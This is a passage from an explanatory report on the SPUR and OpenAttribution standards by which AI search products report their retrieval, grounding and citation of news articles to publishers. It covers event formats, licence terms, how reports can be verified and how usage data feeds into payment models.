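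A SPUR event is the same whether an article supplied one date or the entire answer, unless the report also includes the amount of text, as OpenAttribution's sample does. COUNTER's totals reflect the amount better, but they depend on how a company divides its texts into chunks. An article of 1,400 words makes 14 chunks of 100 words or 5 chunks of up to 300, so two systems that used all of it could report very different totals. The unique count doesn't depend on chunk size, but it also doesn't show how much of an article was used.

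COUNTER handles long conversations better than OpenAttribution. Its total counts each time a chunk goes into a response during a session, so an article that contributes one chunk to each of five answers should get a total of five and a unique count of one. OpenAttribution counts grounding across the whole session, so it would apparently give the article a count of only one.

Excluding the discarded articles was too restrictive for some purposes. Carpenter and colleagues had already said that COUNTER needed measures of everything an AI system assesses, alongside meaningful use, and an update on 23 October 2026 added them. Mellins-Cohen (2026) explains in *AI best practice phase two* that "total retrieved investigations" count every time an AI system pulls an excerpt during its initial search, even if the answer doesn't use it. Each of the 30 publishers in the example would now get one retrieved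 investigation. The new figures don't inflate the older measures, which still count only excerpts that the system picks for the final answer.

The two standards differ partly because different people need the numbers. A library has to decide whether to renew a journal subscription, and counting articles that a system retrieved but discarded doesn't help it decide. A news publisher negotiating with an AI company also has reason to care about discarded articles, since the company took a copy of each one and the publisher may have paid to serve it. COUNTER Metrics' *Best Practice on AI usage* (2026), the October version of the guidance, limits its reports to the level of the whole article or chapter and refers publishers who want more detail to related initiatives.

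The October update also maps SPUR's events onto COUNTER's measures. An AI company doesn't have to follow COUNTER's rules itself, because it can send a publisher unprocessed usage data and let the publisher convert it into COUNTER figures. In principle, one feed of SPUR events could then serve both a publisher's licensing team and its library customers. According to Research Information's *Measuring Usage in the Age of AI*, publishers were unlikely to implement the new AI measures much before the end of 2026, so many libraries may not see the results for some time.

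## How a usage report is written, sent and required by a licence

### From OpenAttribution to version 1.0

Much of the method for reporting these events is older than SPUR's draft. OpenAttribution had published the first version of its specification by March 2026, judging by its *Changelog* (2026). Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, also wrote OpenAttribution's launch announcement, *An open standard for AI content attribution*, which lists nine supporting members, including Awin, CJ and Rakuten Advertising. Most of the nine work in affiliate marketing, where websites earn a commission when readers buy through their links.

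This background explains some features that look odd in a format for news. For example, an AI company can report that a session ended in a purchase, and the purchase amount.

SPUR's June draft, version 0.1, is very probably based on OpenAttribution's specification, because both have the same five events and use the same names for several settings. OpenAttribution now also maintains a shopping profile, a set of extra requirements for that particular use, which uses SPUR's format.

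At OpenAttribution's launch, Springer wrote that the standard "has to be neutral or it cannot do its job". OpenAttribution gives every member one vote and planned a steering committee that would include AI platforms. SPUR's board consists of news organisations, so an AI company could reasonably doubt that the standard is still neutral in that sense.

Springer asked for comments by 10 July, and SPUR later extended the deadline by two weeks. Springer told Tobitt that SPUR wanted the draft "pulled apart before anything hardens". Abu-Fadel reports that SPUR added images, video and audio in version 1.0 and made the standard easier to combine with C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a photograph or other file. OpenAttribution's format already had an optional label for text, image, video or audio, so version 1.0 presumably does more than add a label.

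The field names, levels and sample files that follow are from version 0.1 documents, and version 1.0 may have changed some of them.

### Finding the publisher and fetching the page

Suppose the AI search product, answering the earlier question about interest rates, finds a promising article at example.com/rates. Before fetching the article, the product looks for the publisher's manifest, a small file at a fixed address on the publisher's website. The manifest described in OpenAttribution's *The .well-known file* has three entries: the version of the format, a verification token and the endpoint, which is the web address where programs should send events.

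The token shows that the publisher controls the site. OpenAttribution issues it when the publisher registers, and the publisher copies it into the manifest. OpenAttribution then fetches the manifest and checks that the token matches. From then on, it assigns any event about a page on that domain to the publisher's account.

SPUR's manifest has a different file name and also lists the domains the publisher claims and the keys for checking signatures. An AI system can keep a copy of the manifest for an hour or more instead of looking it up for every article. OpenAttribution's page on the file still marks this lookup by AI systems as "future", although its software for delivery networks already uses the manifest.

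The system then requests the article. It can add an identifier to the request, a long random string created for this one fetch that contains nothing about the user. The publisher's server or delivery network can copy the string into its own event. If the AI company's event has the same string and page address, the receiving service can match both events to one fetch. OpenAttribution's *Reporting paths* describes the two events as independent evidence of the same retrieval.

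The identifier is optional. If the AI company leaves it out, the publisher still gets both events but cannot reliably match them, and it may count the fetch twice. For a stored copy, there is only the AI company's event.

### What an event contains

The system now has the article and loads it into the model's context. A report of these two steps could look like this, with invented values and with short labels in place of the long random identifiers:

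```json
{
  "session_id": "session-81",
  "events": [
    {
      "type": "content_retrieved",
      "id": "event-1",
      "source_role": "agent",
      "content_url": "https://example.com/rates",
      "content_telemetry_id": "fetch-507",
      "timestamp": "2026-10-12T09:00:01Z"
    },
    {
      "type": "content_grounded",
      "id": "event-2",
      "source_role": "agent",
      "content_url": "https://example.com/rates",
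      "timestamp": "2026-10-12T09:00:02Z",
      "data": {
        "tokens_ingested": 1100,
        "cached": false,
        "scope": "session"
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| session_id | The conversation or task that both events belong to |
| type | Which of the five uses took place |
| id | A label for this event alone |
| source_role | Who is reporting, in this case the AI system |
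| content_url | The web address of the article |
| content_telemetry_id | The identifier that the system sent with its request for the page |
| timestamp | When the event took place |
| tokens_ingested | How much text the system loaded, in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process |
| cached | Whether the text came from a stored copy |
| scope | How long the grounding applies, in this case for the whole session |

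An English word averages a little more than one token, so 1,100 tokens is an article of roughly 800 words.

In OpenAttribution's *Agent integration*, a citation event can also include the length of the excerpt and whether the article was the primary source, a supporting source or only mentioned. Another field records whether the answer quotes, paraphrases, refers to or contradicts the article.

But nearly all of this detail is optional. For a citation, an AI company has to report only one thing about the content, the article's address. Two companies could therefore both follow the format while one sends far more useful reports than the other.

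### Delivery to the publisher

The AI company sends the events to the endpoint, using a key that identifies it to the receiving service. Under OpenAttribution's instructions, the company can send each event as it happens or upload a whole session at the end. Publishers can register themselves with OpenAttribution, but AI companies have to apply for approval.

A publisher can run its own receiving server or use a shared service such as OpenAttribution's. A shared service has to keep publishers' data separate, because one session often involves several competing publishers. In OpenAttribution's service, a publisher's key gives access only to events about domains the publisher has verified. If an answer draws on the Guardian and the Telegraph, each sees only the events for its own article.

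The separation may not be complete, because the events a publisher can download include the session identifier. Two publishers that compared their files could probably find the sessions that used content from both publishers.

OpenAttribution's sample summary for the product review site Wirecutter shows roughly what a publisher would see. It has 14,720 retrievals, 9,100 reported by the delivery network and 5,620 by AI systems. Only the AI systems' events are grouped into sessions, 3,891 in total, because a delivery network cannot tell which conversation a request came from. The publisher can also break down the figures by AI company and article.

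A feature for shops and affiliate networks shares more information by letting an AI product add a token to a link. The site that the user lands on can use the token to look up which articles the session retrieved and cited, including those from other publishers. Both the AI company and the owner of the cited articles have to switch this feature on, and the token expires after 90 days.

### Who can send events

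OpenAttribution calls the sender's position its source role. There are four:

| Role | Who it is | What it can report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The publisher's own web server | Fetches that reach the server |
| Edge | A delivery network | Fetches that reach the network |
| Index | A content marketplace or licensed collection | Fetches through the marketplace, and some clicks |
| Agent | The AI system | All five events |

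Reports from the origin, edge and index roles mostly give a publisher more complete figures for retrieval.

One company can be both the index and the agent. When Microsoft's Copilot takes an AP story from Microsoft's own marketplace, for example, Microsoft would send AP two reports of the same fetch.

### How much an AI company reports

OpenAttribution defines three conformance levels, based on how many of the stages an emitter reports. At the retrieval level, it reports only fetches. At the grounding level, it also reports which articles it loaded into the context. At the attribution level, it reports the whole session, including citations, engagement and the outcome. OpenAttribution doesn't require emitters to reach any particular level.

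The level names may not have been final. The sample in OpenAttribution's shopping profile requests a level called "citation", which isn't one of the three.

Four privacy levels determine how much the report contains about the user's conversation. Suppose someone asks: "My fixed mortgage ends in March and I've just lost my job. Did interest rates change this week?" The publisher could learn the following, with invented wording for the middle two levels:

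| Privacy level | What the report contains about the question |
|---|---|
| Full | The user's exact words, and the text of the answer |
| Summary | "User with a mortgage asks about a change in interest rates" |
| Intent | "News question" |
| Minimal | Nothing, only which article the system used and how much of it |

OpenAttribution's *Specifications* describes the four levels as free of personally identifying information. This is doubtful for the full level, because people tell chatbots their names, illnesses and money troubles. An AI company would have to remove such details from every question before sending it, and even a summary could reveal more than the user expects. The minimal level is much safer, though the address of an article about a rare disease still suggests what the user asked about.

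Publishers don't need the user's words to count uses, but they might still want them, because knowing what people ask could help an editor decide what to cover. The interests of publishers and users probably differ most on this point.

### How a licence requires reports

A manifest gives an AI company an address for its reports, but it can't oblige the company to send any. The SPUR Coalition's *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile* therefore puts that obligation in the licence. A publisher can ask for different reports in each licence while keeping a single manifest for its website.

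The profile has one grade, "Compliant". To earn it, an AI company has to report individual events rather than totals, send them in real time and deliver them to an endpoint the publisher has chosen. OpenAttribution allows a whole session to be uploaded at the end, but that would presumably be too slow for this grade.

An AI company can earn the Compliant grade at any of the three conformance levels, so it could be Compliant while reporting only fetches, the one stage publishers can already partly observe. A publisher that wants to know about grounding has to ask for it in the licence.

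SPUR's example shows how to do this in RSL, the licensing system that AP has endorsed. Boyer, Chen and colleagues, in *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0*, define it as a vocabulary for licence terms that software can process. The example adds a short reporting declaration to those terms:

| Part of the declaration | Value in the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| type | telemetry | The licence requires usage events |
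| profile | The address of SPUR's profile | SPUR's requirements apply |
| endpoint | An address at telemetry.example.com | The events have to arrive there |
| conformance_level | grounding | The AI company reports fetches and groundings |
| privacy_level | minimal | The AI company may leave out everything about the conversation |
| manifest | The address of the publisher's manifest | The AI company can look up the publisher's domains and keys |

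Of the last three settings, only the conformance level is compulsory. In this example, the publisher would receive no data on citations, presentations or clicks unless the AI company volunteered it. The publisher would have to ask for the attribution level to be sure of getting it.

The privacy setting in a licence sets the minimum that the AI company has to disclose, and the company may disclose more. Under "minimal", the company has to disclose very little, but it could send the whole conversation and still comply, so the setting doesn't protect the user. A licence set to "full" would oblige the company to hand over users' questions. Any upper limit has to come from elsewhere, such as privacy law or the company's own promises to its users.

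The licence and the manifest both give the endpoint. SPUR's documentation describes the manifest as the transport "of record", so the manifest's address presumably takes precedence if the two differ. AI companies can send events to a receiving service that passes on to each publisher only its own events, instead of sending them straight to every publisher's server. This seems much more practical for a company that uses thousands of sites.

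### A wire story on a customer's website

These rules work well for a newspaper that publishes its articles on its own site, but less well for AP, because so many of its stories appear on other companies' sites.

If an AI system fetches an AP story from a newspaper's website, it looks up the newspaper's manifest and sends an event containing the page's address to the newspaper's endpoint. AP does not receive the event, because it can only see events about its own domains. This is an inference from OpenAttribution's general rules, which assign events by domain.

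The gap could be large. In an invented example, AI products ground 1,000 answers in an AP story, taking the text from apnews.com for 50 of them and from customers' sites for the other 950. AP's account would show only the 50, so AP would miss 95% of the uses even if every AI company reported perfectly.

| Where the AI system gets the AP story | Who would probably receive the report |
|---|---|
| apnews.com | AP |
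| A newspaper's website | The newspaper |
| A marketplace that AP supplies | AP, if the marketplace reports an AP web address |
| A feed that AP sends to the AI company | Whoever the contract names |

Other news agencies, such as Agence France-Presse, would have the same problem.

The definition of the address field may offer a way around it. OpenAttribution's instructions for AI systems define the field as the address that the system fetched, but the glossary defines it as the content's "canonical URL". A web page can contain a tag that names another page as the canonical, or main, version. If a newspaper's page names the copy on apnews.com, an AI system that follows the glossary might report AP's address, and AP would get the event. The newspaper would then get no report of a fetch from its own site, and it might object.

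An identifier that doesn't depend on the web address would help, but it wouldn't be enough by itself. OpenAttribution's format has an optional field for one, intended for identifiers like the permanent numbers that scholarly articles and books have. AP could give each story such an identifier and ask customers to include it in their pages. If an AI system then fetched the same story from five newspapers, anyone with access to all five reports could see that it was one story.

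The identifier would have to stay on the customer's page, even when an editor shortens the story or merges it with local reporting. The AI system would have to find the identifier and include it in the event. Even then, the receiving service would send the event to the newspaper, because it routes events by domain. AP would therefore need the service to send it a copy of every event that contains an AP identifier.

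The format also has an optional fingerprint, a code that software calculates from the content, but this is even less suitable for tracking wire stories. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, so a story would no longer match if a newspaper rewrote one sentence. C2PA could be more useful for AP's photographs, because the record of origin can stay attached to the file, but only if customers' publishing systems don't remove it.

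AP could also ask its customers for access to their data. OpenAttribution lets a content owner give another organisation permission to see its data, and only the owner can withdraw that permission. But the other organisation then sees everything the owner sees, so a newspaper that gave AP access would also show it the figures for the newspaper's own journalism. Many newspapers would hesitate to show this to a supplier they negotiate prices with, and AP would need permission from thousands of them.

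AP's contracts could instead require customers to pass on only the events about AP stories. Each customer would then have to pick those events out of its own reports, which would be much easier if each one contained AP's identifier.

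## Whether the reports can be checked

Suppose an AI company reports that it grounded 600 answers in one newspaper article last month. The report is authentic if that company sent it. It is accurate if the company did ground all 600 answers in the article, and complete if it grounded no others in it. It is comparable if a second company that used the article in exactly the same way would also have reported 600.

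SPUR's standard secures the first of these much better than the rest:

| Property | What the standard offers |
|---|---|
| Authentic | Keys that identify the sender, and signatures, which the June draft did not yet require |
| Accurate | A second report of some retrievals, but very little for the other events |
| Complete | The same second report, which can expose some missing retrievals |
| Comparable | Shared definitions, with gaps |

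An AI company needs a key to send events to a receiving service, so an outsider can't easily send reports in the company's name. OpenAttribution has drafted a separate identity standard, AIMS, which lets a publisher verify which AI agent is requesting its content and match that agent to the reports it sends.

Comparing reports from different companies is harder, because companies could still count stored copies and long conversations differently. SPUR intends to assess companies for its Compliant grade, but the requirements it lists cover the format and delivery of reports, not their accuracy.

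### Who can observe each event

According to Langer, SPUR acknowledged in its draft that retrieval is the only one of the five events with an independent observer. Langer points out that the other four are reported by the same company that would be billed.

Publishers can check some reports of engagement. When a user clicks through to an article, the publisher's own server records the visit. OpenAttribution also lets the site where the user lands report the click, if the AI company attached a token to the link. But the publisher has no record of a user copying a passage or expanding an answer, because these happen entirely inside the AI product.

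If a licence charges for each grounding, every grounding the company reports adds to its costs. This can skew the reports even if the company is honest. Its finance staff have a reason to look for a software bug that reports events twice and inflates the bill, but nobody who can see a bug that drops events and lowers the bill has much reason to complain. Over time, the errors that remain uncorrected will probably favour the company. A fixed fee weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because the figures may affect the price of the next licence.

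OpenAttribution lets a publisher's server report retrievals of its own pages, so publishers paid per retrieval also have an incentive to report too many. They can't inflate the number of groundings in the same way, because only the AI system reports those.

### What a signature proves

To sign a report, an AI company uses a secret key to calculate a code from the report's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code matches the report and was made with the company's secret key. If somebody changes a figure in the report from 600 to 700 in transit, the code no longer matches.

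The calculation uses only what is in the report. A company that grounded 1,000 answers and reported 600 would still produce a valid signature, as would a company that invented all 600. According to Langer, SPUR's draft acknowledged that a signature would establish who reported an event, but not that the event happened or that the company had reported every event it should have.

More elaborate cryptography has a similar limit. Elkhatabi's *Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers*, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a ledger with independent timestamps that lets outsiders recompute and audit the records a company discloses. This would make it hard for an AI company to delete awkward records just before an audit. But the checks begin once records enter the ledger and do not cover how the data was produced, so a grounding the company never recorded would still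 be missing.

### The missing 400

In an invented example, an AI company fetches an article once and stores a copy. It grounds 1,000 answers in that copy over the following month, but reports only 600 of them. The publisher wants to know whether the figure of 600 is right, so it compares the report with everything else it has:

| Publisher's evidence | If 600 groundings took place | If 1,000 took place |
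|---|---|---|
| Fetches in the server log | 1 | 1 |
| Fetches that match the company's report | 1 | 1 |
| Groundings in the report | 600 | 600 |
| Signature | Valid | Valid |

The two columns are identical, and would be even if 10,000 groundings had taken place. If the company also reports a retrieval each time it reads the stored copy, the publisher also sees 600 reported retrievals, but its log can confirm only the first. The other 599 have no match in the log, which is normal for a stored copy and doesn't suggest that anything is wrong.

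At a hypothetical price of one cent per grounding, the publisher would receive $6 for this article instead of $10. Across 10,000 similar articles, it would lose $40,000 in a month.

The publisher can't tell whether the company hid the 400 deliberately or forgot to connect its voice assistant to the reporting system. A sudden failure is easier to notice, because groundings would drop while fetches continued as before, but a steady omission of 40% from the first day produces no drop. Kovrr's *The Three Questions Every AI Telemetry Claim Should Survive*, a company blog post about AI agents in general, points out that switched-off telemetry looks the same as a week with little activity.

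Langer calls such figures "directional intelligence, not invoice-grade truth" until somebody verifies them. This seems right, though whether they are useful even as a rough guide depends on what the company leaves out. If it omits 40% of the groundings for every article, the publisher can still see which articles AI products use most. But if it omits everything from the voice assistant, articles that people mostly ask about aloud will look less useful than they are.

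### Audit rights

Buttle's first answer is to negotiate audit rights into licences. An auditor could look at the AI company's internal records, choose some groundings at random and check whether the company reported them.

In the example, where 40% of the groundings went unreported, an auditor who checked ten groundings would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one omission. If the company had left out only 1%, the auditor would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one.

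The auditor needs records that are separate from the reports. If the same software writes both the internal log and the reports, any grounding it misses will be absent from both, and the auditor's sample will show no errors. Kovrr points out that in cloud computing the provider, rather than the customer, writes the audit log of the customer's actions, and argues that AI agents' telemetry has no such separation. An auditor could look for records that the AI company keeps for other purposes, such as billing business customers or investigating faults, but these may not list the articles behind each answer.

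Audit rights also depend on bargaining power. The SPUR Coalition could recommend a standard audit clause, but it leaves commercial deals to its members, so each publisher would have to negotiate the clause into its own contract. AP might manage this, but a local news site with no licence has no contract to add the clause to.

A regulator can sometimes force a company to disclose information even when no contract requires it. Rijo (2026), in *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*, reports that France's competition authority, acting on complaints from two French publishers' groups, ordered Meta on 8 July 2026 to resume good-faith negotiations with publishers and hand over remuneration data within 15 days. Publishers would still have to check that data, and the order concerned payment negotiations, not a continuous feed of usage events.

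### Intermediaries

Buttle also expects companies between publishers and AI developers to check reports on publishers' behalf. TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS have told SPUR that they plan to build the standard into their products. SPUR has not decided what form enforcement should take. It publishes the standard and expects a market of analytics and audit companies to grow around it.

How much such a company can check depends on what data it receives. An intermediary that receives only the reports could find duplicates, impossible times and figures that look odd next to those of an AI company's competitors. In the example, it would still see 600 groundings, because the AI company reported 600.

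An intermediary that delivers the articles can check the reports better, especially if the licence bans stored copies. The AI company would then have to fetch an article again for every answer that used it. If it used the article in 1,000 answers, the intermediary would count 1,000 fetches, which nobody outside the company could otherwise observe. This would also make answers slower and more expensive, and the publisher would still need some way to know that the company wasn't keeping a copy.

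The intermediary has to be independent too. If Microsoft's marketplace and its Copilot assistant both report the same fetch, AP still has reports from only one company.

### Matching reports from several senders

Matching is the only check OpenAttribution has designed in detail so far. It uses the identifier that an AI system can send when it requests a page.

The method can expose missing retrievals. If a publisher's delivery network records 500 fetches by an AI company's crawler and the company reports 300, the publisher has good reason to ask about the other 200. Those may have come from another scraper posing as the company's crawler. The identifier would help settle the matter, but the AI company decides whether to include it.

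OpenAttribution also suggests using its optional content fingerprint to resolve disputes. A publisher that kept old versions of an article could use the fingerprint to work out which version the system had.

None of this finds the missing 400 groundings. The publisher and the AI company agree completely about the single fetch.

### Test questions

Publishers can check some reports without anyone's permission by using the AI product themselves. A newspaper could ask it about an old article that almost nobody else is likely to ask about. If the product cites the article in 20 answers and the company reports only 12 citations, the newspaper has good evidence that the reports are incomplete.

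Groundings are harder to test because the user can't see them, but an answer sometimes reveals one. If an uncredited article is the only source of a fact in the answer, the system has probably used that article. It might also have learned the fact in training, so recent articles make better tests. The method doesn't work well for AP, because the AI company may have correctly sent the event to a newspaper that ran AP's story.

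Test questions also can't establish a total. They cover only the products the publisher tests, so they would miss the 400 if all of them came from a voice assistant the publisher didn't test. An AI company could recognise a publisher's test accounts and report their sessions more carefully than others.

Commercial tools for this sort of testing exist. The IAB, an advertising trade body, found more than 20 companies selling tools that measure visibility in AI answers, but little consistency in their methods or results, according to Marketing Dive. Checking a report is easier than measuring visibility because the publisher only needs to know whether the events from its own test answers arrived. It doesn't need a representative sample of everybody's questions.

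### The comparison with advertising

Buttle argues that fraud was once rampant in online advertising but became a far smaller problem as verification became part of the industry's infrastructure. "We're on that journey with licensing," he told Langer.

Advertising's record is more mixed than this suggests. In 2016 Facebook disclosed that for about two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. Advertisers had relied on Facebook's own figures, much as publishers would rely on an AI company's reports of groundings.

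In 2020 the British advertisers' association ISBA and the accounting firm PwC tried to trace 267 million advertisements from the advertiser to the publisher's page. They could match only 12% from end to end, and they couldn't account for 15% of the advertisers' money, partly because data formats differed. When they repeated the exercise in 2023, the unexplained share of the money had fallen to 3%. This improvement supports SPUR's case for a common format, but it came decades after online advertising began, and it concerned where the money went, not whether real people saw the advertisements.

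The comparison works best for presented events, which resemble advertisements appearing on a page. Verification companies can put their own code into an advertisement and measure what happens on the reader's device. An AI company could allow similar code in its app to measure which articles the app shows. Publishers most need to check grounding, but it takes place on the AI company's servers, where no outsider's code runs.

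Cheating by an AI company would be considerably harder to detect than advertising fraud. A dishonest seller of advertising usually invents views, and an investigator can examine the record of each false view for signs of a bot. An AI company that wanted to cheat would leave events out, so the investigator would have no suspicious record to examine.

Advertisers also had the advantage of being the buyers, so they could refuse to spend money with a website that blocked verification. Publishers are the sellers, and the AI companies hold both the money and the data. Buttle replies that the market has to develop so that accurate data benefits both sides. An AI company that pays by use might want reliable figures, particularly to stop publishers or marketplaces from overcharging it. But it already has its own figures, so it needs outside verification much less than the publishers do.

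The largest platforms could also end up controlling the measurement. Digiday raises this concern about advertising in AI products, where new standards could simply pass control of measurement from one generation of dominant technology companies to the next.

### Evidence and user privacy

More detailed reports are easier to check, but the detail comes from people's conversations. At OpenAttribution's minimal privacy level, the publisher gets little more than the article's address and the amount of text. It could receive 600 almost identical lines and be unable to tell a real grounding from an invented one. If it also had the user's question and the answer, it could judge whether the article was relevant and perhaps whether the model had used it, but it would be reading strangers' private conversations to do so.

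Giving up this privacy would not make the reports more complete. If an AI company reported 600 of 1,000 conversations, a publisher with the full text of those 600 still wouldn't know about the other 400. An auditor could look for missing events without the text, by comparing the reports with a list of sessions and the article addresses loaded in each one. The auditor could examine that list at the AI company without passing it on.

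The conflict is therefore greatest when checking whether an article influenced an answer, because someone has to read the answer to judge that. An independent auditor could read a small sample under strict confidentiality, with names and other personal details removed. The company would still have to keep conversations long enough for the audit, which may conflict with a promise to delete them.

### SPUR's technical committee

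SPUR scheduled the first meeting of its technical committee for 15 October 2026 to discuss "auditing and evidencing". According to Abu-Fadel, this included how publishers can assess the signals that AI systems report. The technology company FuzeBox AI announced in a press release, *FuzeBox AI Named Founding Co-Author of SPUR Coalition Technical Committee* (2026), that SPUR had named it a founding co-author of the committee. The release describes the task more ambitiously, as defining how publishers can independently confirm AI companies' reports.

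The committee does not appear to have published anything since. When Sweeting reviewed SPUR's progress on 19 October, four days after the planned meeting, he described its work on proofs of concept and its new advisory board but did not mention an audit method. That doesn't mean much yet, because a few weeks is not long to solve a problem like this. The committee could usefully start with routine rules, such as which internal records an AI company has to keep, for how long, and how an auditor should sample them.

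## How usage data relates to permission and payment

A usage report can be accurate and still leave open whether the AI company had permission to use the article and how much it owes. Publishers rely on other systems for those questions. SPUR's standard does one of five jobs:

| Function | What it settles | Main systems | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing access | Whether an AI company may use the content | robots.txt, Google's opt-out controls | Widely used, but a crawler can ignore robots.txt |
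| Stating terms | The conditions for using it | RSL, CoMP | Written, but few news sites display RSL terms |
| Proving origin | Who made the content and whether anyone changed it | C2PA | In use, mostly for pictures and video |
| Measuring use | What the AI system did with it | SPUR's standard, AI companies' own reports | Version 1.0 is out and voluntary |
| Paying | Who gets how much | Direct licences, marketplaces, a new collective, Google's pilot | Running, with mostly small or secret sums |

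### Refusing access

A robots.txt file can only allow or refuse a crawler. Google also offers publishers a control called Google-Extended, which covers the training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app, according to Erickson in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*. A newer switch covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* warns that sites that opt out will get no traffic from these features.

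Britain's competition regulator required Google to let publishers refuse this use without losing their place in ordinary search results, as Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*. Google first offered the opt-out to a small group of British sites and planned to extend it worldwide, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

SPUR's standard could show whether a refusal worked, though a company that ignores refusals is unlikely to send reports that prove it. If a publisher opts out in March and still receives reports of grounded events in April, the AI company must be using a stored copy or getting the article from somewhere else. The publisher's server log would show only that the crawler had stopped coming.

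### Stating terms

RSL lets a publisher attach conditions to its permission. The publisher can allow free use, ask for credit, require a subscription, or charge for each crawl or each inference, according to Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing*. An inference is one run of a model, such as to write an answer.

A publisher can bill for crawls using its own records or those of its content delivery network. But to charge per inference, it needs something like SPUR's grounded events, which an RSL licence can require the AI company to send.

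News publishers have been much quicker to endorse RSL than to use it. IPTC's *RSL — License* finds a link to RSL terms in the robots.txt files of only 2 of 502 news publishers, Bild and the Guardian. Publishers can attach the terms in other ways, so more of them may be using RSL.

CoMP, short for Content Monetization Protocols, also covers payment and crawler management. A publisher could use CoMP to agree to a crawl, then use SPUR's standard to learn how AI systems used its content.

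### Proving origin

A C2PA record can show that a photograph came from AP and whether somebody edited it. It doesn't count uses or collect money, so an AI product could repeatedly show a photograph with a valid record without paying anyone.

The record and a usage event could still be useful together. The event would show that a product presented a picture, and the record would identify whose picture it was, which matters when the product took it from an AP customer's website. But SPUR's standard doesn't depend on C2PA or any licensing system.

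### Measuring use

Google also provides usage figures. It has added reports to Search Console, its free service for website owners, that show how often a site's pages appear in AI search features. Search Engine Roundtable points out that the reports leave out clicks. Under SPUR's standard, Google would report both clicks, which count as engaged events, and groundings that never led to a visible link.

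### Paying

Marketplaces such as TollBit charge AI companies for access to publishers' pages. Publishers on these marketplaces have good reason to want SPUR's standard included, and TollBit plans to include it. If TollBit charges for each fetch, reports of groundings would show publishers how much an AI company used each page it paid to fetch.

The non-profit behind RSL, now called the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), is taking a different approach. Yahoo became the ILC's first licensee in November 2026, for its AI search engine Scout, as Guaglione (2026) reported in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. More than 3,000 media brands and publishers take part, according to *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*, an article by 久遠 (2026) on the Japanese trade site Media Innovation.

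Yahoo pays one blanket fee for everything in the collection. The ILC won't disclose the amount, but co-founder Doug Leeds told Guaglione that the fee depends on the licensee's revenue and that the percentage rises as revenue grows. A start-up would therefore pay little at first.

Usage data then determines how the ILC divides the money. According to the RSL Collective's documentation, the licensee reports its use to the collective, which passes the data and payments to partner companies that pay the publishers they manage and charge a service fee. The ILC's rules take account of retrieval, grounding, display and credit. These categories are close to SPUR's events, so reports in SPUR's format could probably supply most of the counts needed.

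Google is also testing payments, in what it calls the AI contribution pilot. It pays about 100 digital publishers according to how much their content contributes to AI answers, as reported in The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. The amounts vary enormously:

| Participant | Reported payment |
|---|---|
| One that joined early | More than $1 million a year |
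| One that joined a few months before the report | About $50,000 to $60,000 so far |
| Several smaller sites | Less than $1,000 over several months |

Google's pilot payments came to less than 0.1% of advertising revenue for several small and midsize sites. Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, points out that this figure can't apply to the publisher earning $1 million, although some coverage presented it as the average for the whole pilot. At 0.1%, that publisher would need $1 billion in advertising revenue, and The Information's sources said the payment was a larger share of its revenue than that.

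Google doesn't publish a formula for the payments, and participants say the amounts change from month to month without explanation. *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that one executive in the pilot described it as a deal in which Google uses the content and decides for itself what the content is worth. Several larger publishers have refused to join, hoping for a better offer.

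SPUR has no part in the pilot, and its standard doesn't verify Google's payments. But if Google also sent SPUR's events, a participant could see whether a smaller payment resulted from fewer groundings or a lower payment per grounding.

### A fixed fee or a price per grounding

The simplest use of the data is to calculate what an AI company owes. If a licence sets a price of one cent per grounding and the company reports 200,000 groundings, it owes $2,000. If the licence sets a fixed fee, the publisher can divide the fee by the number of groundings to find the rate it has been getting, and use that rate in the next negotiation.

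Take two invented publishers. A large news agency expects AI products to ground 500 million answers a year in its stories, and a small local title expects 200,000. An AI company offers each of them a choice between one cent per grounding and a fixed fee that comes to the same amount if the forecast is right:

| Annual income | Use halves | Use matches the forecast | Use doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
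| Agency, fixed fee | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Agency, per grounding | $2.5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Local title, fixed fee | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Local title, per grounding | $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

With a fixed fee, the AI company risks paying for stories it hardly uses, but it pays nothing extra if use doubles. With a price per grounding, the publisher earns less when use falls, and the AI company pays more when use rises.

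The agency has more money at stake. It has to pay its correspondents whether or not anybody asks an AI product about their countries, so a shortfall of $2.5 million would hurt. But it is large enough to negotiate a compromise, such as a guaranteed minimum of $4 million with payment per grounding above that. It would then receive $4 million, $5 million or $10 million in the three cases. The AI company would probably want a lower rate in return.

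For the local title, $2,000 might not cover a lawyer's fee for reading the contract, so it would be better off with standard terms through a marketplace or a collective. Use of its reporting is also likely to be more erratic than use of the agency's, because it covers one place. If AI products grounded 3 million answers in the title's reports during the week of a rare flood in the town, it would earn $30,000 under the price per grounding, fifteen times the fixed fee for the whole year.

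A collective that distributes a percentage of a licensee's revenue spreads the risk differently, because publishers depend on the licensee's success and compete with one another for shares. Suppose a licensee pays in $1 million and reports 100 million groundings, all with equal weight, so each earns one cent. If groundings double the next year but the licensee's revenue stays the same, each earns half a cent. The local title's work could then be used twice as often and earn no more than before.

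A fixed fee is safe only until the contract ends. Google plans to stop paying publishers an annual fee for featuring their articles in Google News, and those that don't join its newer AI programme will eventually lose the money, according to a report summarised in PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*. Usage data could help a publisher argue for a renewal. If the agency learned that its stories had grounded a billion answers, it could show that its $5 million came to only half a cent per answer and ask for $10 million. A figure of 250 million might weaken its case, but the AI company would have known that figure anyway.

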